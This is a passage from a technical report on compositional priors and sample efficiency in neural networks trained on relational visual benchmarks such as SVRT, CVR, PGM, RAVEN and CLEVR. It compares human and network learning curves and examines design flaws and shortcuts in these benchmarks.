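# Compositional priors and sample efficiency in neural networks trained on relational visual tasks

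## What are relational visual tasks, and why might composing them help learning?

Relational visual tasks are tests in which the right answer depends on how the objects in an image relate to one another, rather than on what any single object is. Psychologists have long used them to study human reasoning, and machine learning researchers use them to study neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting numerical weights. Much of the interest is in sample efficiency, which is how accurate a learner becomes with a given number of training examples. People often learn a new visual rule from a handful of images, while networks have tended to need hundreds or thousands. One proposed explanation is that people reuse what they already know. Someone who can judge whether two shapes match and which of them is larger should need little practice to learn a rule that combines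 the two judgements.

In one relational visual task, each image contains two irregular closed outlines, drawn and placed at random. In half of the images the second outline is an exact copy of the first, and in the other half it is a different outline. The learner must sort the images into these two groups. A program that names objects doesn't help, because the outlines have no names and "a squiggle and another squiggle" fits every image. Studying one outline closely doesn't help either, because it could have come from an image in either group.

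Another task, from *A Benchmark for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (Zerroug, Vaishnav and colleagues, 2022), presents four images, one of which breaks a rule that the other three follow. In one version, each image contains two copies of one outline and two copies of another, and two of the four shapes are large and two are small. In three of the images, copies of the same outline are the same size. In the odd image, each outline appears once large and once small. Counting outlines or sizes separately can't identify the odd image, because the counts are the same in all four. The learner has to check which size goes with which outline, so the rule is composite, combining one elementary relation on shape with another on size.

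Stabinger, Peer and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts*, distinguish perceptual concepts such as "cup", which can apply to one object, from relational concepts such as "same", which need at least two. Neural networks do well at recognising single objects. In *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026), networks matched or beat people at recognising drills, plungers and safety pins in glimpses of a fifth of a second or less, though people did much better on baskets, plates and vases. Seeing how objects relate is a separate skill. Ullman (1996) pointed out in *Visual Cognition and Visual Routines* that a person can see how two parts might fit together without having seen either part before.

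### The Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test

The task with two outlines is the first of 23 problems in the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test. Fleuret, Li and colleagues (2011) used the test in *Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test* to compare people with the learning programs of the time. Each problem has two categories of small black-and-white images, and a computer program can generate as many of either as an experimenter wants. The rules involve relations such as containment, contact, alignment and symmetry. No image fits both categories, so a learner that has grasped the rule can classify every image correctly.

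Twenty people aged 18 to 21 attempted all 23 problems. They saw one image at a time, assigned it to a category and immediately learned whether they were right, while earlier images stayed on the screen in their correct groups. They succeeded if they gave seven correct answers in a row, and failed if they saw 35 images without doing so. Of 460 attempts, 397 succeeded, and in those the participants saw an average of 6.27 images before the run of seven began. Most needed fewer than 20. The average somewhat overstates how quickly people learned because it excludes the 63 failures, though more than half of those were on four problems.

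Fleuret and colleagues then trained two standard methods on the same problems. The better one, boosting, adds up the votes of 1,000 simple threshold tests on measurements of the image, such as counts of black pixels or the directions of edges. With ten examples per category, boosting did no better than guessing. With 10,000 examples, its error fell below 10% on only 11 of the 23 problems. The table shows boosting's results on six of the problems, using its richest set of measurements.

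| Problem and rule | People who learned it (of 20) | Mean images before success | Boosting error after 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: small shape inside the large one | 20 | 2.60 | 6.9% |
| 1: two shapes identical | 19 | 3.26 | 1.6% |
| 19: identical apart from size | 19 | 4.95 | 38.7% |
| 21: identical apart from size and rotation | 13 | 13.08 | 49.6% |
| 16: three shapes mirror the other three | 11 | 12.45 | 0.0% |
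| 6: two pairs of identical shapes, with equal distances within the pairs | 8 | 16.63 | 23.8% |

The machine did better than the people on Problem 16. It needed only 100 examples to bring its error below 4%, because its measurements included a Fourier transform, which describes the image as a sum of repeating waves and exposes mirror symmetry directly. When boosting had only pixel counts to work with, its error on the same problem was still 30% after 10,000 examples. The number of examples a learner needs therefore depends heavily on what is built into it before training.

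A low error rate is also weak evidence that a learner has found the intended rule. In the first category of problem 8, a small shape lies inside a large one. A single threshold on how widely the black pixels scatter separates the categories with 9% error, without using any notion of "inside". Such a feature is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the answer in the training data without the intended reasoning. Animals find shortcuts too. Ullman describes octopuses that learned to tell squares from diamonds and then treated triangles as diamonds, apparently because they had been checking for a pointed top.

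The participants' two decades of visual experience weaken the comparison with people, and Fleuret and colleagues doubted whether young children would do as well. Neither of the two machine methods was a deep neural network, so the 2011 results do not settle what networks can do. In 2021, Stabinger and colleagues reviewed the work on deep networks and judged that relational tasks remained hard for them. In *VisRes Bench*, Malagurski Törtei, Dahou and colleagues (2025) tested rules on one attribute separately from rules that combine several, and still found clear limits in the relational reasoning of vision-language models, which take in images and text together.

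### Networks, training and testing

Two kinds of network recur in this research. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels beneath it, using the same weights at every position, so it responds to an edge or a corner anywhere in the image. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. A training program sets the weights by repeatedly comparing the network's output with the correct answer and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The residual network, or ResNet, is a widely used convolutional design. Each block of layers adds its input to its output, which makes very deep networks easier to train.

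A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and lets every patch draw information from every other, using learned weights called attention. This should make it well suited to comparing distant parts of an image. But its design assumes less about how images are laid out than a convolutional network's does, and it generally needs more data.

Pretraining means training a network on other data first, and fine-tuning means continuing the training on the task itself. In self-supervised pretraining, the network learns visual features from unlabelled images by solving a problem constructed from those images, such as recognising that two altered images come from the same picture. Pretraining makes the comparison with people somewhat fairer because it gives the network some visual experience before the task.

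An in-distribution test uses new images drawn in the same way as the training images, while an out-of-distribution test deliberately changes something, such as the range of sizes or the colours. Accuracy can differ greatly between the two. Stabinger and colleagues cite work on medical scans in which changing only the tissue contrast made a trained network much less accurate. Compositional generalisation is success on one kind of out-of-distribution test, in which every part of a test item occurred in training but the combination did not.

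### Two meanings of "compositional prior"

In machine learning, a prior is normally an assumption a learner makes before it sees any data. In work on relational tasks, "compositional prior" can mean two different things that are easy to confuse.

Zerroug and colleagues use "compositional prior" to mean a constraint on task design, which is that solving a task must require reasoning over its elementary components. This report calls that constraint a compositional task prior. A compositional inductive bias is a property of the learner, whose architecture, training or internal code favours solutions assembled from reusable parts. *Explain Before You Answer*, a survey of the field by Ke, Hsu and colleagues (2025), also applies the word "compositional" to the learner. It calls a method compositional if it reaches its answer through a series of explicit intermediate steps, such as finding an object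 and then resolving its relation to another.

Building a compositional prior into a task does not give the network a compositional bias. Even if the odd image in the shape-and-size task cannot be found without using both shape and size, training rewards only correct answers. A network may reach them with features that fuse shape and size into one measurement. It then uses both attributes, as the designer intended, but those features are worthless for a new task with a rule about shape and colour. Zerroug and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about the networks they trained, which transferred some skill between tasks but did not seem to learn by breaking a task into its components.

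The same caution applies to explanations of success. A learner that does well may not have decomposed the tasks, even if decomposing them would be enough to do well. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) distinguish sufficient from necessary mechanisms in this way in a case study of visual reasoning in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*. Earlier researchers had suggested that certain tasks require feedback connections, but the case study indicated that networks may manage without them.

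### The argument for reuse

A learner biased towards reusing parts should need fewer examples because it has fewer separate things to learn. The benchmark of Zerroug and colleagues has nine elementary relations: shape, position, size, colour, rotation, flip, count, insideness and contact. These give 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs and 9 × 8 × 7 / 6 = 84 triples, which makes 120 rules even if each pair or triple yields only one. A learner that reuses nothing must learn all 120 separately, while one that reuses parts must learn the nine relations and how to combine them. If each rule or relation took 1,000 examples to learn, the first learner would need 120,000 examples and the second would need 9,000, plus those required to learn how to combine relations.

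The saving on each new rule is even larger. If a learner can already judge all nine relations and knows that the new rule combines two or three of them, it has 120 candidate rules to choose from. An example with a yes-or-no label can at best halve that number, so seven well-chosen examples could be enough (2⁷ = 128). If each set of relations could combine in ten different ways, there would be 1,200 candidates, but the minimum would rise only to eleven examples. These are best cases, because a randomly drawn example often rules out few candidates. They are not evidence that people search such a list, even though seven is close to the human participants' 6.27 images, and the 23 problems do not come from such a list.

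All of this assumes that the learner can recognise the parts separately, that the parts keep their meaning in combination, and that the learner finds the decomposition. The Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test has problems that challenge each assumption. In problem 6 the learner has to compare two distances, but it cannot know which ones until it has found which shapes are identical, so judging distance in isolation is not quite the skill it needs. The meaning of "identical" also changes between problems. Identical shapes can differ in position in problem 1, in position and size in problem 19, and in position, size and rotation in problem 21, so a detector that worked perfectly for problem 1 could fail completely on problem 21. No participant, human or machine, received a list of the parts. A learner that must discover the nine relations from labels on composite rules faces a much harder search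 than one that starts with them, and the count of 120 candidates does not include that search.

### Where the idea comes from

Ullman (1983), in *Visual Routines*, proposed that human vision judges spatial relations by combining a fixed set of basic operations into different routines. For example, one operation can test whether a cross lies inside a closed curve by spreading activity outward from the cross and stopping at any line it meets. If the activity reaches the edge of the picture, the cross is outside. The same operation can start from a dot to test whether a second dot lies within the same curve. Answering a new question therefore requires only a new sequence of the same operations. One argument for the proposal is that a brain could hardly hold a separate detector for every relation at every position. It remains a hypothesis, and Ullman conceded in a later chapter that simple spreading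 should take longer on bigger figures, whereas people slow down very little.

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), used reuse to argue about what kind of machine a mind can be. Someone who learned English by memorising a phrase book might be able to say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. Real speakers who can say one can also say the other, a property Fodor and Pylyshyn called systematicity. They expected it to hold for animals too, so that a creature that can learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle can also learn the reverse. Their explanation was that the two thoughts in each pair contain the same parts, and that each part makes roughly the same contribution to both. Idioms are the exception, since knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean is little help in understanding "kicked the bucket".

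From this they concluded that the mind is not, at the level of thought, a neural network of the kind then popular, because such networks had no representations with parts. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that researchers had already made numerous attempts to build structured representations into networks, so structure could not be the main point in dispute. The reply seems right, but it leaves much of the original argument unanswered. A network without reusable parts may handle both pictures, but nothing in its design ensures that it will.

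*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) provides evidence that composition reduces the number of examples a model needs. Its model represents a handwritten character as a small program that draws pen strokes, built from simpler movements and joined by relations such as "starts at the end of the previous stroke". After seeing one example of an unfamiliar character, the model had to find another instance among 20 candidates. It erred on 3.3% of trials, compared with 4.5% for people and 13.5% for a convolutional network. When Lake and colleagues removed composition by restricting the model to a single stroke per character, its error rose to 14.0%. Reducing the number of background alphabets used for training from 30 to five raised the full model's error only to about 4%, but raised the convolutional network's to above 22%.

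However, the comparison was uneven. Lake and colleagues specified in advance that characters consist of strokes and relations, and they fitted their model to recordings of pen movements as well as images, while the convolutional network was trained only on images. Their model had to infer which strokes made up a new character, but it did not have to learn that characters are made of strokes.

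## How are visual tasks built from elementary relations?

Researchers usually build these tasks with a generator, a program that draws new images to fit a rule, so the correct answer to every problem is known. The shape-and-size task in the previous section comes from the Compositional Visual Relations benchmark (CVR), which was built this way. Zerroug and colleagues chose nine elementary relations for it, each a constraint on one attribute. A size relation, for example, might require two objects to be equally large, and the generator then has to draw sizes that fit. Three of the attributes, count, insideness (one outline contains another) and contact, describe the scene as a whole or how its objects relate. The other six, such as size and flip (whether an outline is mirrored), belong to a single object, which is always a closed outline.

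### From a constraint to an odd one out

CVR's designers describe each scene as a graph in which both objects and relations are nodes. A relation defines a group of objects, and another relation can constrain the group's own attributes. For example, a shape relation can group objects with identical outlines, and a count relation can then fix the number of groups or the number of objects in each. One CVR rule uses n groups of m objects, and the generator picks new values of n and m for each problem. The Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test included only a special case of this rule, in which the learner distinguished three groups of two objects from two groups of three.

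To make a task, a designer chooses the target relations, arranges a scene in which they can occur, and writes two rules. Three of the four images follow the reference rule, and the fourth follows the odd-one-out rule, which must contradict the reference rule only on the target relations. If the targets are shape and size, Zerroug and colleagues do not allow the odd-one-out rule to involve colour or position.

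Any property that the two rules don't specify, such as the range of colours, is a free parameter. The generator can hold it fixed across the four images or randomise it. Randomising more parameters makes the problem harder because the images then differ in more ways that are irrelevant to the answer. Changing which parameters are randomised also produces an out-of-distribution test of the same rule.

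The designers wrote a separate program for each task, rather than a single program that turns any list of relations into a task. The graph and the two rules describe what those programs do. Whether a task has a compositional task prior therefore depends on how carefully the designers wrote its program.

CVR has 103 reference rules:

| What the rule is built from | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| One elementary relation | 9 |
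| One relation composed with itself | 20 |
| A pair of different relations | 65 |
| Three or four relations | 9 |

A relation composes with itself when it applies at two levels. A hypothetical size rule would compare two objects on the left, compare two on the right, and require the size ratios to match. Of the 20 rules that compose a relation with itself, five use size, more than any other attribute. The 65 pair rules cover all 36 possible pairs of relations, with one to four rules each. Only nine rules combine three or more relations, although 84 triples are possible. The full set of rules can therefore provide much more evidence about combining two relations than about combining three.

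### The shape-and-size task in numbers

Zerroug and colleagues published a summary of the program for this task. For each image, the program picks a size *s* and multiplies it by a random factor, given as [2/3, 1/4], to get a smaller size *s′*. It then generates two new outlines and uses each twice. In the first three images, both copies of one outline have size *s* and both copies of the other have size *s′*. In the fourth, each outline appears once at each size. The program then places the four objects and gives them all the same random colour.

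The table shows a problem that this program could produce. The sizes are invented for illustration, in pixels, and the letters stand for outlines.

| Image | *s* | Factor | *s′* | Sizes of the first outline | Sizes of the second outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 2/3 | 24 | A: 36, 36 | B: 24, 24 |
| 2 | 40 | 1/4 | 10 | C: 40, 40 | D: 10, 10 |
| 3 | 24 | 2/3 | 16 | E: 24, 24 | F: 16, 16 |
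| 4 (odd) | 36 | 2/3 | 24 | G: 36, 24 | H: 36, 24 |

A learner that looks only at size finds 36, 36, 24 and 24 in image 4, the same sizes as in image 1. If any image stands out by size, it is image 2, which is the wrong answer. The program draws *s* and *s′* in the same way for all four images, so sizes carry no information about which image is odd. A learner that uses only size must guess, with a one in four chance of being right.

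Shape alone fails for the same reason, and separate lists of sizes and shapes would not help either, since the program chooses the two independently. The odd image differs in the ratio of the smaller size to the larger between two copies of the same outline, which is 1 in the first three images and 24/36, or 2/3, in the fourth. To find that ratio, the learner must first work out which outlines match so that it knows which sizes to compare.

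The task doesn't require comparing images, though. Each image follows or breaks the rule by itself, so a network trained only on this task could learn to detect a mismatched pair and check the images one at a time. Another CVR rule combines colour and size, so that the larger object is the same colour across images. A single image with a large red object and a small blue one isn't enough to tell whether the larger object must be red, so the network has to compare images.

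### Matrices and question programs

Other benchmarks combine their parts differently. In a Raven-style matrix, named after a family of intelligence tests from the 1930s, eight panels fill all but the last place in a three-by-three grid, and the solver chooses the missing panel from a set of candidates, usually eight. People were generating such matrices by procedure before machine learning researchers took an interest in them. Yang and Kunda (2023) recount in *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* that Hornke and Habon hired university students in 1986 to carry out a written procedure by hand, and obtained 648 matrices.

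*Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Barrett, Hill and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM) dataset. Its basic unit is a triple of a relation, an object type and an attribute. For example, "progression, shape, colour" makes the shapes steadily darker or lighter along a row or column. Five relations, two object types (shapes and lines) and five attributes would make 50 triples, but many are unworkable, for instance because lines in PGM have no size. Shapes appear in 20 of the workable triples and lines in nine.

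Each matrix contains one to four of the 29 triples. The 29 triples form 29 × 28 / 2 = 406 pairs, six of which combine a rule on the number of shapes with a rule on their positions. Those two attributes constrain each other, so Barrett and colleagues excluded the six pairs and kept 400. The generator then chooses values that satisfy the triples. It either holds the remaining attributes constant or lets them vary as distractors, as long as they create no other meaningful relation. The best network answered 78.3% of test questions correctly without distractors and 62.6% with them.

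RAVEN, a dataset from 2019, has more varied layouts. Zhang, Gao and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for RAVEN*, describe a grammar that divides a panel into parts, such as left and right or outer and inner, and fills each part with objects. It yields seven layouts. Four rules apply to five attributes: the value stays constant along the row, rises or falls in steps, follows from the first two panels by addition or subtraction, or is one of three values that every row contains in a different order. Zhang and colleagues left out arithmetic on shape type as counterintuitive, which leaves 19 of the 20 possible combinations. Number and position again share a rule, so a set of objects follows four rules at once. Rotation and uniformity vary as noise.

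In both datasets the rules are mostly independent. Someone can work out how colour changes along a row without knowing anything about size, and vice versa. Yang and Kunda note that the two generators very rarely make the variation of one element depend on that of another. The shape-and-size task requires a stronger kind of composition, because the learner must match the shapes before it can use the sizes.

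*CLEVR* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016) pairs computer-rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders with questions in English, and each question has a small program that computes its answer through a sequence of functions. For "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?", the program selects the cylinders, checks that there is exactly one, collects everything behind it, keeps the cubes, checks again that one remains, and reads off its colour. Each function works on the output of the one before, so an early mistake can make every later step wrong. The questions come from 90 families, each with a program template that has up to 19 blanks. Filling the blanks produced nearly a million questions, 853,554 of them unique.

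| Benchmark | Parts | How they combine | How freely scenes vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVR | 9 elementary relations, 103 rules | One relation can constrain groups that another defines | New random outlines, positions mostly off any grid, continuous values |
| PGM | 29 triples, 400 workable pairs | One to four triples side by side | Fixed slots; 7 shape types, 10 sizes, 10 greys |
| RAVEN | 19 combinations of rule and attribute | Four rules side by side | 7 layouts; 5 shape types, 6 sizes, 10 greys |
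| CLEVR | Basic functions, 90 question families | Each function works on the previous one's output | 3 to 10 objects at random positions; 96 kinds of object |

The totals in the table count different things. Each CVR rule has its own hand-written scene, while a pair of PGM triples is just two entries from a list, so PGM's 400 pairs are not four times as varied as CVR's 103 rules. The last column matters at least as much as the totals. Zerroug and colleagues argue that random outlines make it harder for a network to rely on rote memorisation, which using seven shapes in fixed slots does little to prevent. Other generators, such as *COGITAO* (2025), compose transformations of objects on a grid instead of relations between them.

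### How a design can fail

Random attributes can give a problem two defensible answers. Zerroug and colleagues describe four images with one object each: small and green, large and green, small and green, small and blue. The second image is the odd one out under the size rule, and the fourth is under the colour rule. If an irrelevant attribute takes one of *k* equally likely values in each image, the probability that exactly one image differs from three that agree is 4(*k* − 1)/*k*³, which is 50% with two values and 3.6% with ten. In three quarters of these cases, the accidental outlier is not the intended one. CVR draws colours from a continuous range, so exact matches hardly ever occur, but three similar greens and a blue have much the same effect.

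A network trained on the size rule alone can overcome this because its training never rewards attention to colour, but a network trained jointly on many rules cannot, since identical images may have different correct answers under different rules. Zerroug and colleagues therefore gave jointly trained networks a rule token, a vector that identifies which rule applies. The token removes the ambiguity, but it also removes part of the task, because the network no longer has to infer the rule from the images. The network must still learn how each rule is composed, because Zerroug and colleagues supply only a task number with each problem, which doesn't indicate, for example, that a rule combines shape with size.

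Counting has a different weakness. Zerroug and colleagues believe, but did not test, that networks may solve the elementary count task with a shortcut such as summing the pixels in the image. If every object covers about 300 pixels, three objects cover 900 and four cover 1,200, so the total is enough to determine the count. A designer could shrink the objects in the four-object images to 225 pixels each so that they also total 900, but then the size of any one object is enough. Since the total equals the count multiplied by the average size, no design can hold the total and the average size constant while the count changes. The designer can only vary the sizes so widely that neither reliably indicates the count.

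RAVEN's answer sets let a solver find the correct answer without looking at the matrix. Each of the seven wrong candidates differs from the correct one in a single attribute. A solver who works from the matrix must therefore combine all the rules being tested, since ignoring any of them leaves more than one candidate. But the correct answer also has the most common value of every attribute. Suppose that three wrong candidates differ from it in shape type, two in size and two in colour. The correct type then appears in five of the eight candidates, and the correct size and colour in six each. Hu and colleagues pointed this out in 2021, as did Benny and colleagues separately. According to Yang and Kunda, networks given only the answer sets reached accuracies from above 70% to above 90%, and some did better than they had with the whole problem.

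Hu and colleagues repaired the answer sets in a version called Impartial-RAVEN, or I-RAVEN. For each problem they chose three attributes, took one wrong value for each, and used all 2³ = 8 combinations of right and wrong values as candidates. Each of these values appears in exactly four of the eight candidates, so a majority vote no longer reveals the answer. But the candidates agree on every other attribute, so the solver can ignore the rules on those attributes.

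Benny and colleagues built each answer set in RAVEN-FAIR one candidate at a time, changing one attribute of a randomly chosen existing candidate. The correct answer comes first, so it has the most chances to be copied. If each choice is uniform, it has on average 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/7 ≈ 2.6 direct neighbours, compared with 1.75 for the average candidate. Yang and Kunda therefore warn that a solver could learn over many problems to favour candidates with many neighbours. Networks trained only on the answer sets scored below 20% on both repaired versions, where guessing gives 12.5%.

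CLEVR's question generator rejects a question about "the cube to the right of the sphere" if several cubes fit that description, or if the scene has only one cube, because then the sphere is irrelevant. Some questions that pass these checks still allow shortcuts. If a scene has two cubes and both are brown, a network can give the colour of "the cube behind the cylinder" without finding the cylinder. Such a question needs fewer steps than its program contains, so Johnson and colleagues deleted functions from each program until they reached the shortest version that still gave the right answer. On questions about an object's attributes, errors rose with the length of this shortened program but not with that of the original.

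Wu, Kreiss and colleagues (2021), in *ReaSCAN*, found a broader flaw in gSCAN, a dataset of navigation instructions meant to test compositional understanding. Its scenes were so constrained that a model could succeed without interpreting the instructions compositionally.

### Checks a designer can run

Because a generator has a full description of each scene, it can test whether a finished problem has another valid answer. The verifier in *Game2Real-Bench* (2026), a set of generated visual games, recomputes each answer and searches for alternative solutions wherever a task needs a unique one. The equivalent for CVR would be to try the other 102 rules on every problem. But if the generator removes only the problems in which colour singles out the wrong image, then whenever colour singles out an image in the remaining problems, that image will be the right answer, and the check will have created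 a new shortcut. The generator should remove every problem with an accidental outlier, including those where the outlier is the correct answer.

Withholding part of the input is a good test for leaks. Barrett and colleagues trained a network on PGM's answer panels alone, and it scored 22.4%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. That leak is small compared with RAVEN's. Johnson and colleagues gave a network CLEVR's questions without the images. It did no better than chance on colour questions but answered 42% of counting questions correctly, which shows that the wording and the uneven spread of answers helped. For the shape-and-size task, a designer could withhold the shapes in one test and the sizes in another, and accuracy should stay near 25% in both.

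Task designers should test separately whether simple statistics, such as pixel total or scatter, reveal the answer, because they can do so even when the rule seems sound. The generator in *RuleForge* (2026) screens each set of problems against predefined statistics unrelated to the target rule and rejects near-duplicate scenes. Storage order can also reveal the answer. In CVR's files, the odd image is always the last of the four, so a network trained without shuffling them will reach perfect accuracy whether or not it has learned the rule.

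Held-out tests need the same scrutiny as training problems. In one of PGM's tests, every matrix contains at least one of seven triples, out of 29, that were withheld from training. But a matrix can have up to four triples, and the others may have appeared in training. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) points out that a model can rely on those familiar triples. Its own test avoids the problem by using rows that each follow a single rule and withholding five of the 40 rules from training.

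These checks catch only the shortcuts that a designer anticipates or that the chosen test network finds. Changing the free parameters catches more, because a shortcut that works for one range of sizes or colours often fails for another. For example, halving the size of the objects should defeat a network that counts by summing pixels, but not one that counts the objects themselves. CVR includes 1,000 problems with altered parameters for each rule.

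## How many examples do networks need, compared with people?

In a study by Zerroug and colleagues, people given 20 problems for each CVR rule they attempted chose the odd image correctly 78.7% of the time. The best network in the same comparison scored 45.7% with 20 training problems per rule and reached 78.3% only with 1,000. This is the source of the often-repeated figure of "50 times" as many examples. The gap is large on any reading, but its exact size depends on the measure, the choice of network and what counts as an example.

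### Measuring sample efficiency

The basic tool is a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples. For CVR, Zerroug and colleagues trained each network with 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 problems per rule and tested it on new ones. Guessing gives 25%. *COGITAO* uses 100 to 100,000 examples per transformation, on the grounds that transformers rarely learn much from 100. CVR's starting size of 20 makes it possible to compare networks with people.

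"Fifty times" compares learning curves at a fixed accuracy rather than at a fixed number of examples, and such multiples change with the accuracy chosen. In joint training, where one network learns all 103 rules, a ResNet-50 with random starting weights needed 500 examples per rule to reach 52.1%. A copy with self-supervised pretraining reached 50.3% with 50, a tenfold saving. At about 59%, the saving was fivefold (200 examples instead of 1,000). With 10,000 examples, both versions scored above 93% and pretraining no longer saved examples.

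A network's average accuracy can hide large differences between rules. With 1,000 examples per rule, the randomly initialised ResNet-50 averaged 59.2%, but it scored 100% on the elementary rules for position, size and insideness and 26% on the one for colour. On the two rules that combine shape with size, it averaged 51%. Zerroug and colleagues therefore also count the rules on which a network exceeds 80%, and this network did so on 34 of the 103. The count treats 79% on a rule the same as 25%. It can also rank networks differently from the average. With 10,000 examples, the randomly initialised ResNet-50 had the higher average (93.7% against 93.1%), but the pretrained one passed 80% on more rules (97 against 93).

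Two further measures reduce a whole learning curve to one number. The simpler is the mean of the six accuracies, which the benchmark's designers call the area under the curve. The other is their Sample Efficiency Score (SES), a weighted mean that gives more weight to small training sets:

SES = Σ aₙwₙ / Σ wₙ, where wₙ = 1 / (1 + log n)

Here aₙ is the accuracy with n examples per rule. The formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, but the code that Zerroug, Vaishnav and colleagues (2022) released uses natural logarithms. The table shows the calculation of the score for the jointly trained, randomly initialised ResNet-50.

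| Examples per rule | Accuracy (%) | Weight | Accuracy × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27.5 | 0.250 | 6.9 |
| 50 | 28.2 | 0.204 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 29.9 | 0.178 | 5.3 |
| 200 | 33.9 | 0.159 | 5.4 |
| 500 | 52.1 | 0.139 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 59.2 | 0.126 | 7.5 |
| Sum | | 1.056 | 38.0 |

Dividing 38.0 by 1.056 gives 36.0, the published score. Logarithms to base 10 would give 36.5. The unweighted mean is 38.5, or 38.4 in the published table, a difference small enough to be rounding. (The summary table in the code repository swaps the headings of the two measures, so 38.4 appears there as the SES.)

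The score favours small training sets only mildly. The weight at 20 examples is about twice the weight at 1,000, so ten extra points of accuracy at 20 examples add 2.4 to the score, while ten extra points at 1,000 add 1.2. Zerroug and colleagues describe the weights as "reversely proportional" to the number of examples, but weights strictly proportional to 1/n would make the 20-example result count 50 times as much as the 1,000-example result. ResNet-50 would then score 29.2, not far above chance.

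A network can therefore get a good SES without learning much from few examples. ResNet-50 scores higher in joint training than in individual training, where a separate network learns each rule (36.0 against 33.7), yet individual training gave slightly better accuracy at every training-set size up to 200. The joint network's higher score came from its accuracy at 500 and 1,000 examples. The first columns of the results are therefore a better guide than the score to how well a network learns from a handful of examples.

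### How the networks compared

The comparison covers five networks. ResNet-50 and ViT-small, a vision transformer, have equal numbers of adjustable weights. SCL and WReN are designed for Raven-style matrices, and SCL-ResNet-18 is SCL with a small ResNet to process the images. Zerroug and colleagues also tested pretrained networks. Some had self-supervised pretraining on a million unlabelled CVR images, some had learned to recognise objects in ImageNet (a large set of labelled photographs), and some came from CLIP, a system trained to associate images with text. The table gives accuracy in joint training.

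| Starting point | Network | 20 examples per rule | 1,000 | Rules above 80% at 1,000 | SES | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | ResNet-50 | 27.5% | 59.2% | 34 | 36.0 | 93.7% |
| Random | ViT-small | 27.3% | 31.4% | 3 | 28.4 | 58.7% |
| Random | SCL | 25.8% | 46.2% | 27 | 32.2 | 56.9% |
| Random | WReN | 26.8% | 42.3% | 20 | 30.9 | 64.5% |
| Random | SCL-ResNet-18 | 26.4% | 64.0% | 42 | 37.6 | 78.9% |
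| Self-supervised | ResNet-50 | 44.3% | 79.2% | 59 | 57.0 | 93.1% |
| Self-supervised | ViT-small | 39.3% | 60.7% | 41 | 44.7 | 81.6% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 32.0% | 69.5% | 48 | 43.4 | – |
| ImageNet | ViT-small | 27.9% | 47.2% | 24 | 31.7 | – |
| CLIP | ResNet-50 | 28.7% | 74.4% | 53 | 43.7 | – |
| CLIP | ViT-base | 31.1% | 78.8% | 62 | 48.9 | – |

Without pretraining, the networks learned almost nothing from 20 examples per rule, and the best scored 2.5 points above chance. ResNet-50 could learn the rules with more data, reaching 93.7% with 10,000 examples per rule, or just over a million problems in all. Zerroug and colleagues infer that failure with small training sets comes from inefficient learning, which seems right for ResNet-50. The case is weaker for SCL and ViT-small, which were both still below 60% with 10,000 examples per rule.

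The best choice of network also depends on the amount of data. SCL-ResNet-18 scored almost five points higher than ResNet-50 with 1,000 examples but almost 15 points lower with 10,000. Adding a ResNet to SCL raised its accuracy at 1,000 examples from 46.2% to 64.0%, which the designers take as a sign that the two parts complement each other. But ResNet-50 scored 59.2% without a reasoning module, so most of the improvement may come from better vision.

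All three kinds of pretraining helped, and self-supervised pretraining on CVR images helped most. This is poor evidence that self-supervision is the better method, because those images came from the same generator as the test problems, while the ImageNet and CLIP networks were pretrained on other data. The advantage of familiar images was greatest when labelled examples were scarce. The self-supervised ResNet-50 led the CLIP transformer by 13 points with 20 labelled examples per rule, but by less than half a point with 1,000.

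Zerroug and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks outperform transformers on all their measures in most data regimes. The next table compares ResNet-50 with the transformer under each kind of training.

| Starting point and training | ResNet-50 SES | Transformer SES | Training-set sizes (of six) at which ResNet-50 was more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, individual | 33.7 | 31.3 | 5 |
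| Random, joint | 36.0 | 28.4 | 6 |
| Self-supervised, individual | 52.4 | 54.9 | 1 |
| Self-supervised, joint | 57.0 | 44.7 | 6 |
| ImageNet, joint | 43.4 | 31.7 | 6 |
| CLIP, joint | 43.7 | 48.9 | 0 |

The claim holds for randomly initialised networks and for most of the joint training. It fails when each network is pretrained with self-supervision and then learns a single rule. In that setting, the transformer was ahead at every number of examples per rule up to 500, though by only 0.1 percentage points at 500. Its 46.7% with 20 examples per rule is the best result for any network with that many examples, under any kind of training. The CLIP result also goes against the claim, but the CLIP transformer was ViT-base, which is larger than ViT-small, so the result may partly reflect model size rather than architecture.

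Colour is another exception. In individual training with 1,000 examples, ViT-small learned the elementary colour rule perfectly, while ResNet-50 reached 68%. In joint training, ViT-small fell to 69% and the other four networks stayed close to chance. Convolution helps on many CVR rules, particularly those on insideness and contact, but its advantage doesn't hold for relational learning in general.

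### The human test

Zerroug and colleagues tested 21 people on 45 tasks, made up of the nine elementary rules and 36 composite rules picked at random. Each person attempted six tasks, with 20 problems in each. The table shows how people and networks did on these tasks, with the networks again in joint training.

| Learner | Accuracy with 20 problems per rule | Tasks above 80% | Accuracy with 1,000 | Tasks above 80% |
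|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78.7% | 26 | – | – |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised | 45.7% | 7 | 78.3% | 25 |
| ViT-small, self-supervised | 38.7% | 6 | 60.3% | 17 |
| SCL-ResNet-18 | 26.8% | 0 | 64.1% | 18 |
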